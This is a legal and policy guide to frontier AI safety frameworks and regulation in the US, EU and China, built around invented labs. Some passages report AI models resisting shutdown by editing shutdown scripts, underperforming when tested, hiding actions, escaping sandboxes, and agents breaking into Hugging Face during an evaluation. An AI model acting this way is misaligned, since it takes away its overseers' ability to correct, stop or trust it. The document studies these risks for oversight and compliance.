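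California's law appears more stable. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lists no amendments to the section on frameworks since the 2025 act added it. The legal head should still check the bills the governor signed at the end of the 2026 session, since new California statutes generally take effect in January.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its staggered dates are easy to misread. The disclosure statement is due in 2027, and the framework duty begins in 2028. The act gives no separate start date for the transparency reports, which suggests that they begin when the act takes effect. A cautious lab will have these reports ready by January 2027.

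### How a voluntary sentence becomes enforceable

Before these laws, a lab that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. In California, a large developer now violates the law if it fails to comply "with its own frontier AI framework." The attorney general can prove a violation with a sentence from the lab's website and a record of what the lab did, without showing that anyone was harmed or that the model became more dangerous. The severity of the violation does affect the penalty.

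All three laws excuse a false or misleading statement if the lab made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so a lab that meant to run a required test in March but forgot has still failed to comply with its framework.

The European route is less direct. A signatory that ignores its framework breaks a commitment under the voluntary code. It also loses its most convenient evidence that it meets Article 55, which the Commission can enforce with fines.

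#### Two versions of one promise

Suppose the draft framework for Heron's lab contains this sentence:

> We regularly test our models for dangerous cyber capabilities and take appropriate action on the results.

The legal head and the technical safety lead could replace it with this:

> We will run our full cyber evaluation on each frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and at least every six months while it is the most capable model we offer. If the model solves half or more of the eight-hour challenges, we will switch off its advanced cyber features for unverified users within 48 hours.

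The six-month interval comes from METR's template, which has exceptions for cases such as a model that hasn't changed since its last report.

Suppose the testing team gets busy with the next model and nobody evaluates Heron for nine months. The attorney general would have to argue under the vague version that once in nine months isn't "regularly", and the lab would have a decent chance of winning. The lab would have been in breach of the testable version for three months, and the attorney general could prove it from the dates alone.

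The vague sentence is therefore safer for the lab. This is a serious objection to making frameworks binding, because the labs that promise the most take on the most legal risk. California's law does little to prevent vague wording, since a lab can describe how it "approaches" a topic in very general terms.

A lab still has good reasons to choose the testable version. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the lab handles each topic, and "appropriate action" gives little detail. A lab that publishes only sentences like that might be violating the law from the day it publishes them. If a lab writes that it tests "regularly" but has tested once, the attorney general may also have a case that the statement is misleading, even if the lab hasn't clearly breached the framework. Engineers have to work from the text too, and they can't tell from "regularly" whether to book the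 testing team for June.

The legal head can make the testable version safer by specifying what the lab will do when something goes wrong. For example, the framework could say that if an evaluation will be late, the head of testing will record the reason, tell the board within five days and block new cyber features until the test is complete. A lab that follows these steps would still comply with the framework when a test is late. The exception has to be narrow, because wording such as "except where impracticable" would make the commitment vague again.

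The engineers should also test the 48-hour limit before the lab publishes it. If they take four days to switch off the features, the lab needs to set a longer limit or find a faster way to switch them off.

The lab can also change a promise in its framework before breaking it, but an amendment wouldn't cure a breach that has already happened. Because the lab has 30 days to publish a modified framework, staff might be following one version while the public reads another. The lab can avoid this with an internal rule that no change takes effect until it is on the website.

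### Whether federal law displaces the state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three state laws. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) wrote on December 2 that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts. Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where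 the two conflict.

An executive order can direct federal officials to sue a state, but it doesn't repeal the state's law. A court could still strike the law down. Lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's AI Act might have tested this, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled. The legal head should therefore treat the three state laws as binding and follow the litigation.

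Congress could displace the three state laws. The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, which covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which is most of what the three laws do. On November 19, one of the bill's two sponsors published an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

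The states have prepared for a federal law to differing degrees. California's SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois would let a lab comply with its whole act by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but those rules would have to include independent audits. California and New York allow something similar, but only for incident reports.

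### Heron's lab in February 2027

In this invented example, the lab that trained Heron is in Toronto and has no office in the United States or the EU. It used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train Heron and another 4 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁶. Its revenue was $350 million (€300 million) in 2025 and $700 million (€600 million) in 2026, at an assumed exchange rate. On February 1, 2027, it opens Heron to paying customers across the EU and the United States.

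Heron's training compute is thirteen times the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes systemic risk and Article 55 applies. The lab should have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that training would pass the threshold, probably while it was still planning Heron. As a company from outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative there. If it has signed the code, its model report has to reach the AI Office before February 1.

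Under American law, the lab is a frontier developer because the compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pre-training Heron took just under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so if an engineer had given the legal head only that figure, the resulting memo would have been wrong.

The lab wasn't a "large frontier developer" under SB 53 during 2026, because its 2025 revenue was below $500 million. It became one on January 1, 2027, because its 2026 revenue was above that limit. SB 53 has no grace period for the framework, so the lab had to have it on its website that day. New York's framework duty began the same day. The 2026 accounts wouldn't have been final by then, so the finance team should have warned the legal head in autumn 2026 that revenue was likely to pass the limit.

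The lab must also file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois before it operates Heron there. Each state can charge $1,000 for every day a statement is missing. Illinois's framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028.

If the Commission fined the lab in 2027, the maximum would depend on its 2026 turnover of €600 million. Three percent of that is €18 million, which is more than €15 million, so the maximum would be €18 million. A year earlier, 3% would have been only €9 million, so the maximum would have been €15 million. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million.

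The American maximum is harder to calculate because the statutes don't specify how to count violations. Suppose the framework promises a monthly test of how often people evade Heron's identity checks, and the lab misses all twelve in 2027. If that counts as one violation, the maximum is $1 million each in California and New York. If it counts as twelve, the maximum is $12 million in California and $34 million in New York, together more than double the European fine. Promising quarterly tests instead would cut the violations to four and the maximums to $4 million and $10 million, so the lab has a financial reason to promise less testing.

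## Finding which Chinese rules apply

Which Chinese rules apply to a lab depends mostly on whether it offers a service to the public in mainland China, and little on its training computation or revenue.

China has no single AI act. The State Council planned to submit a draft AI law in 2023, according to Latham & Watkins (2023). In August 2026, Mondaq's practitioners' guide *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?") still described layers of separate rules on top of general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办, or CAC), the internet regulator, issues most of the AI rules, often jointly with other ministries.

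### Which documents bind a lab

| Document | Date | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定 | In force March 1, 2022 | Binding | Algorithm filing |
| 互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定 | In force January 10, 2023 | Binding | Synthetic text, images, audio and video; algorithm filing |
| 生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法 | In force August 15, 2023 | Binding | Generative AI services for the public |
| 科技伦理审查办法（试行） | In force December 1, 2023 | Binding | Ethics review of research |
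| 人工智能生成合成内容标识办法 | In force September 1, 2025 | Binding | Labels on AI-generated content |
| 网络安全法 (amended) | In force January 1, 2026 | Binding | Network security, with a new article on AI |
| 人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法 | In force July 15, 2026 | Binding | Services that imitate a human personality |
| 人工智能安全承诺 | December 2024 | Voluntary pledge | Companies' safety practices |
| GB/T 45654—2025 | In force November 1, 2025 | Recommended standard | How to test a generative AI service |
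| 人工智能安全治理框架3.0 | Published September 14, 2026 | Guidance | Catalogue of AI risks and responses |

The new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law is less important to a lab than it sounds, because it sets tasks for the state. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes it as combining support for AI development with an emphasis on ethics, risk monitoring and assessment. The provision gives ministries a basis for future rules but doesn't require a lab to run any particular test.

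The "T" in GB/T marks the recommended standard as voluntary, but labs still have reason to follow it. 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) sets requirements for training data, models and safety measures, and includes an appendix on assessment methods. Public policy scholar 贾开 wrote in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that the 2024 technical document that preceded the standard wasn't mandatory but gave regulators an important reference for judging a service. A lab that ignored the standard would have to persuade the regulator that its own tests were as good. CSET's English translation of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, comes with a note questioning how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fast Chinese labs compete and release models.

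The December 2024 pledge is much weaker. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed it through an industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and study frontier risks. The pledge has no penalties and doesn't require thresholds, so a company could honor it without deciding what would stop a model's release. The legal head should still record it in the lab's register of promises.

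### Taking a chatbot through filing

Egret is an invented model from an invented lab in Hangzhou, which wants to offer it to the public as a chat app.

国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (the generative AI measures, 2023) covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China (Article 2). A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力) also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. A lab with a general-purpose public chatbot should assume that the regulator will put it in this category, even though the test sounds narrow.

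**Testing.** The lab carries out the security assessment, or hires someone to do it, and writes the report. The 2024 technical document gives a good idea of what this involves. It listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. The lab needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. When the model was given a random 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable.

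In two further tests, the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample included questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model that avoided politics altogether would fail.

Suppose Egret gives acceptable answers to 930 of 1,000 questions (93%) and refuses 291 of 300 forbidden questions (97%). It passes both tests. But it also refuses 21 of 300 legitimate questions (7%), and the limit is 15 (5%). The engineers have to make it less cautious and then repeat the other tests, because the change may have made it worse at refusing forbidden questions. These pass marks come from the 2024 document, so the lab should check them against the current standard before testing.

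**Filing the algorithm.** The lab files its algorithm through the CAC's online system. The filing includes the lab's name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information the lab proposes to make public. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, notes that both the companies running the service and those supplying the underlying technology have to file. The legal deadline is ten working days after launch. If the papers are incomplete, the authority can refuse the filing, but must give reasons within 30 working days.

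**Filing the service.** This is a separate procedure with a similar name. Egret's lab applies through the local CAC office and completes the filing (备案) with the national CAC. The lab generally has to explain where the model came from, what data it was trained on, what it can do, and how the lab controls content and risk. In practice, it also submits the security assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Officials may then test the model by asking it questions themselves.

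The 2023 measures set no deadline for this decision and list no grounds for refusal. The office can send the application back for more documents or better test results, and the lab can't safely open the service to the public in the meantime. The procedure is called a filing but works much like a licence, so it is hard for the lab to promise a launch date.

After approval, the lab displays the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page. It also labels what Egret generates, including with visible notices and hidden ones in a file's metadata. The lab may need a new security assessment later. An English-language guide on Mondaq lists the triggers, which include a marked increase in users and the spread of illegal content that existing measures failed to control.

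A company that builds a homework app on Egret's API goes through a lighter procedure, called registration (登记), with its local CAC office. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 completed filings and 955 registrations by October 31, 2026. Six months earlier, the totals were 868 and 530.

Substantial fine-tuning can turn the homework company into the provider of a new model that needs its own filing. The August 2026 guide says that no public rule specifies how much fine-tuning is enough, so the company should ask its local office before it trains anything. Getting this wrong has become riskier because missing filings and registrations were a priority of an enforcement campaign that began in April 2026. Regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the campaign's first phase, though not all for missing filings or registrations.

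### How far the binding rules reach

The binding rules mostly target content and public services. In Article 4 of the 2023 measures, 国家网信办 bans content that incites subversion of the state, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or contains pornography or harmful falsehoods. Enforcement has followed the same priorities. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind 筑梦岛, an app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

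These rules partly cover severe risks. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent would produce illegal content, and a good set of test questions should catch it. But counting unacceptable answers doesn't measure how much a model would help a trained chemist, or whether it could break into a power company without supervision. Egret could pass every test in the filing and still exceed the cyber threshold that Heron's lab uses.

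**Open weights.** If Egret's lab only publishes the weights, it's unclear whether that counts as providing a service to the Chinese public. A company that runs an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it to the public has a clearer duty, and generally has to file the service itself. The lab could still have duties as a technology supplier under the deep synthesis rules, but the 2023 measures don't require a separate assessment of what people could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

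They don't require labs to publish safety results either. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. The rest may still have been tested. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, reports that experts think the authorities' caution drives companies to keep information about AI risks confidential.

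**Internal use.** Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) says the regulator added this exemption after public comments on its first draft, and that it greatly reduces the compliance burden during development. Under the exemption, Egret's lab could also give an unreleased model access to its servers to write code for a year without filing anything under the measures. California would require a large developer to submit summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.

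The ethics rules come closest to covering **loss of control**, because they apply to research before release. They require some organisations to have an ethics committee. Outside experts must also do a second review of some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. An agent that runs industrial equipment might qualify, but it is less clear whether a general coding agent would. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments published a draft of more detailed ethics rules for AI, 人工智能科技伦理管理服务办法（试行）. The legal head should check whether a final version has replaced it.

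### What the TC260 framework says about shutdown

The most explicit Chinese official text on loss of control, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is not binding. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260 (全国网络安全标准化技术委员会), prepares it under the CAC's guidance. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) describes version 1.0 as non-binding guidance. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds in it a growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The committee released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

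The Bulgarian article says TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the first official warning that the most powerful models can bypass their protections and resist shutdown. The Chinese original largely supports this, but its wording is more cautious. In section 2.1.1(d), TC260 warns that a model pursuing a task may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions.

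A box below that section gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports (业界相关报道). Some models told to shut down reportedly kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. Some also broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 calls them "individual models" (个别模型) and doesn't name them. The box is therefore evidence that a Chinese standards body takes the problem seriously, but it isn't independent evidence of how often the behaviour happens.

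A Chinese model has since shown similar behaviour. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them.

Version 3.0 also warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards on open models, and that developers can't fix every copy with an update. TC260 criticises closed models too, because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules.

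The document also covers many other concerns, from biased training data to foreign export controls. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean account of the framework, describes a five-level system for grading risks and an appendix on AI agents. The appendix calls for each agent to have its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and human approval for high-risk operations. TC260 grades risks by how people use the AI, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. A frontier lab would still have to decide for itself what score on a cyber test should delay a release.

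Unlike the 2023 measures, version 3.0 of the framework is not legally binding. The legal head should still read it closely, since OhmyNews describes it as the top of a chain that leads to national standards, industry rules and then company practice. The 2024 testing document followed a similar path and became a national standard in just over a year.

### When a Chinese lab offers its models abroad

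Filing in China doesn't help a lab comply with foreign law. If Egret's lab sells API access in Germany, or makes the weights available there as part of its business, the EU AI Act can apply. American state laws may also apply if the lab meets their tests for computation and revenue.

Each model's training computation is worth comparing with the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per training token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. V3 therefore wasn't presumed to have systemic risk, but a successor with twice the active parameters and twice the data would have been. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes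 its scope to do so as broad.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu among the companies that had not signed the EU code. This is a weak source, and the signatories can change in a day, so the legal head should check the European Commission's own list.

Some duties are similar enough to handle together. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. In the EU, generative systems already on the market lost their exemption from machine-readable marking on December 2, 2026, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. One technical system might satisfy both requirements, but the lab can't assume a label in the Chinese format will be enough in the EU.

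Governments can also restrict a service without using an AI law. By early 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from government devices, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.

### Did "systemic risk" come from Brussels?

DeepSeek's policy summary uses the term "systemic risk" (系统性风险). According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the company says that such risks are usually called systemic or frontier risks, and that it will use "systemic" for both. The EU AI Act also uses the term, but the quoted passage doesn't mention the EU, so the shared wording doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek wrote the policy with European law in mind.

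The definition of loss of control is better evidence of a European connection. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the EU code's safety chapter, defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek's definition, as reported in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), is almost the same sentence in Chinese. Both texts then list the same seven items in the same order: self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resisting changes to goals, seeking power, and creating or improving AI autonomously. "Self-reasoning" is such an odd term that two teams are unlikely to have chosen it independently. DeepSeek's four risk areas also match the code's, except that DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

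The wording could have reached DeepSeek through a Chinese document. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia to evaluate one of its models, and *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the resulting report's title as "systemic risk assessment" (系统性风险评估). The report came out on November 25, eight days before DeepSeek's summary. Other parts of the policy look domestic, since DeepSeek's supervising body has the same name (science and technology ethics committee) and minimum size (seven members) as in China's 2023 ethics rules.

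Some of DeepSeek's wording therefore very likely comes from the EU code, directly or through another text. DeepSeek may have chosen the term "systemic risk" because of the EU Act, but that is an inference, and none of these sources confirms it. Even if it's correct, a lab can borrow a good definition without intending to follow the law it came from.

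## Setting thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Drafting a threshold mostly means deciding which dangerous capability it describes, who judges whether a model has it, and what the lab may not do until the safeguards are in place.

The three best-known frameworks change often, so the legal head should check the version number before copying anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April 17. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had apparently not published it by early December, but it had announced many new rules in separate posts.

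| | Anthropic, v3.4 | OpenAI, v2 | Google DeepMind, v3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research |
| Thresholds | CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons; one each for misalignment and automated research | High and Critical for each risk | Critical capability levels, plus "tracked" levels for some risks |
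| Main safeguards | Filters, access controls and weight security for weapons; monitoring and risk reports for misalignment; logs of all critical AI development for automated research | Measures against misuse, misaligned behaviour and theft that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Mitigations supported by a safety case; security standards for the weights |
| Training | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Safeguards required at Critical | Some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level |
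| Internal use | Published analysis within 30 days if a model poses significantly greater misalignment or automation risks | Safeguards required at Critical; misalignment risks from internal use also covered | Safety case for large-scale use of models that reach the levels for AI research |
| Release | Weapons protections in place; published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Safeguards required at High and Critical | Approved safety case |

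A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### What the levels mean

A model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. An undergraduate science degree counts as basic training, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The lab has to imagine a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates from top programmes. The model reaches CB-2 if it lets this team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

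At CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters. At CB-2, it promises to extend those protections to more kinds of use. It recommends a much tougher standard for the whole industry, with security that could stop even well-funded attackers from stealing the weights, but doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

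OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law sets a lower threshold for catastrophic harm, at more than 50 people or $1 billion. A framework built only on OpenAI's definition would therefore not cover some disasters that California counts as catastrophic.

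OpenAI handles this with a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to cover the Californian and European rules. Anthropic likewise deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. This lets a lab revise its voluntary policy without rewriting its legal filing each time. Separate documents may not keep the voluntary policy out of court, though, because SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title. The legal head should at least check that the two documents don't contradict each other.

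The labs also disagree about which risks their frameworks should cover. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the revised framework requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and argued that a problem that needs a response from society can still need one from the lab.

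Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. It added a level for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to AI News' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains*. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for manipulation or cyberattacks. A lab that signs the European code has to assess both anyway, so it is mostly choosing which document to put them in.

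### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's framework works very differently at its two cyber levels. A model is High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* in December that the company was planning as though its new models could reach High. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the first model on that basis, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and said in the system card that it was applying the level as a precaution.

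A High rating requires safeguards before release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use, and reserved the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users. A month later, it built on the same approach for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. Precautions are fairly easy to take at this level because the lab can add filters and identity checks after it has trained the model.

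Critical models are harder to handle because OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires safeguards during their development. A lab can only test a model that it has at least partly trained, so when it discovers that a model is Critical, some of the development that needed safeguards is already over. The framework didn't specify what adequate safeguards for a Critical model would be, but it required OpenAI to halt development until OpenAI had specified them.

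This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI found early signs that its next model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer.

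OpenAI made the designation on September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began the release on September 3 and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, and an outsider can't check whether Astra's early training met the Critical standard because no published standard existed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that the sections on safeguards generally didn't say how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, so the document wasn't "much of a commitment". OpenAI has since partly conceded this. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the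 company considers the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

Another lab can avoid the same position by writing the safeguards for its highest level while its models are well below that level. The lab should also let someone treat a model as over the threshold before the proof is complete, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Rules for internal use

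In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released the agents, so rules that applied only at release would not have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) sets out the rules the company adopted afterwards. A model passes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. During research it stays in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and frontier training runs without live internet access. OpenAI tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out. Once staff start using a model for practical work, monitors cover every internal deployment in which the model can use tools.

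OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI is still working on a framework for them.

Anthropic's policy relies more on disclosure. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses misalignment or automation risks significantly above those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could use the model throughout those 30 days without breaching this rule. Anthropic's regular risk reports must also cover any internal model with significantly greater risks of this kind, which always includes models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, which acts as a gate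 in practice, but the policy itself doesn't require it. The review still has some force because Anthropic promises either to keep to the practices it describes in a risk report or to report noteworthy deviations.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case for large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the levels for AI research, a change it announced in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

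A gate before internal use protects better against a model's escape or theft than an analysis published a month later, which can't undo either. But a gate is slower, and researchers will look for ways around it if every experiment needs a committee's approval. The legal head can help by defining "internal use" narrowly enough to exclude a two-hour test in a sandbox but still include an agent left running on the company's code over a weekend.

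### Drafting choices

#### Capability or risk

A lab can set thresholds for capability, meaning what a model can do, or for risk, meaning how much harm the lab will tolerate. Capabilities make better warning signs because engineers can test for them early. But a capability result isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Heron solves 56% of its cyber challenges whether it is available to ten vetted researchers or ten million strangers, but the risk depends on who can use it.

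Most frameworks therefore require work to begin when a model reaches a certain capability, and to end on a judgement about risk. Anthropic's recommendations at CB-1, for example, call for a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls for future levels. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid, which is fair, since the right filters for a model in 2028 are hard to name in 2026. The drawback is that two competent people can disagree about whether an argument is strong, whereas with a list they can at least see when an item is missing.

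#### Fixed levels or comparison with other models

Comparing models is often easier than measuring their danger in absolute terms. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has analysed in public. It can apply this test without knowing exactly how dangerous the models are.

Comparing a model with rivals' models is more dangerous, because if five labs each show that their new model adds little to the risk from the other four, all five can release, and can do the same next year from a higher baseline. A fixed baseline prevents this. For CB-2, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so the baseline stays the same when other models improve. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk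 report.

OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits for the industry, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own chief scientist accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

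#### Numbers or expert judgement

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has one of the clearest numbers in any framework, but it has still caused a lot of trouble. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a major reason.

The policy illustrates a doubled rate of progress with an example in which, in a normal year, computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9×. At double the rate, two such years of progress happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81×. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate of progress, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

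In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the twofold threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR also estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold falls well inside that interval, so the data can't show whether Anthropic is above or below it.

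On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, a judgement based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations matters because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. But it also makes the decision hard to check, because Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for readers to assess them.

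The number was still useful because it let METR say precisely where it disagreed, which would have been hard with a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" alone. The lab should treat such a number as the point at which someone has to decide, and should set it low enough that being wrong by a third isn't a disaster.

#### Firm commitments or stated aims

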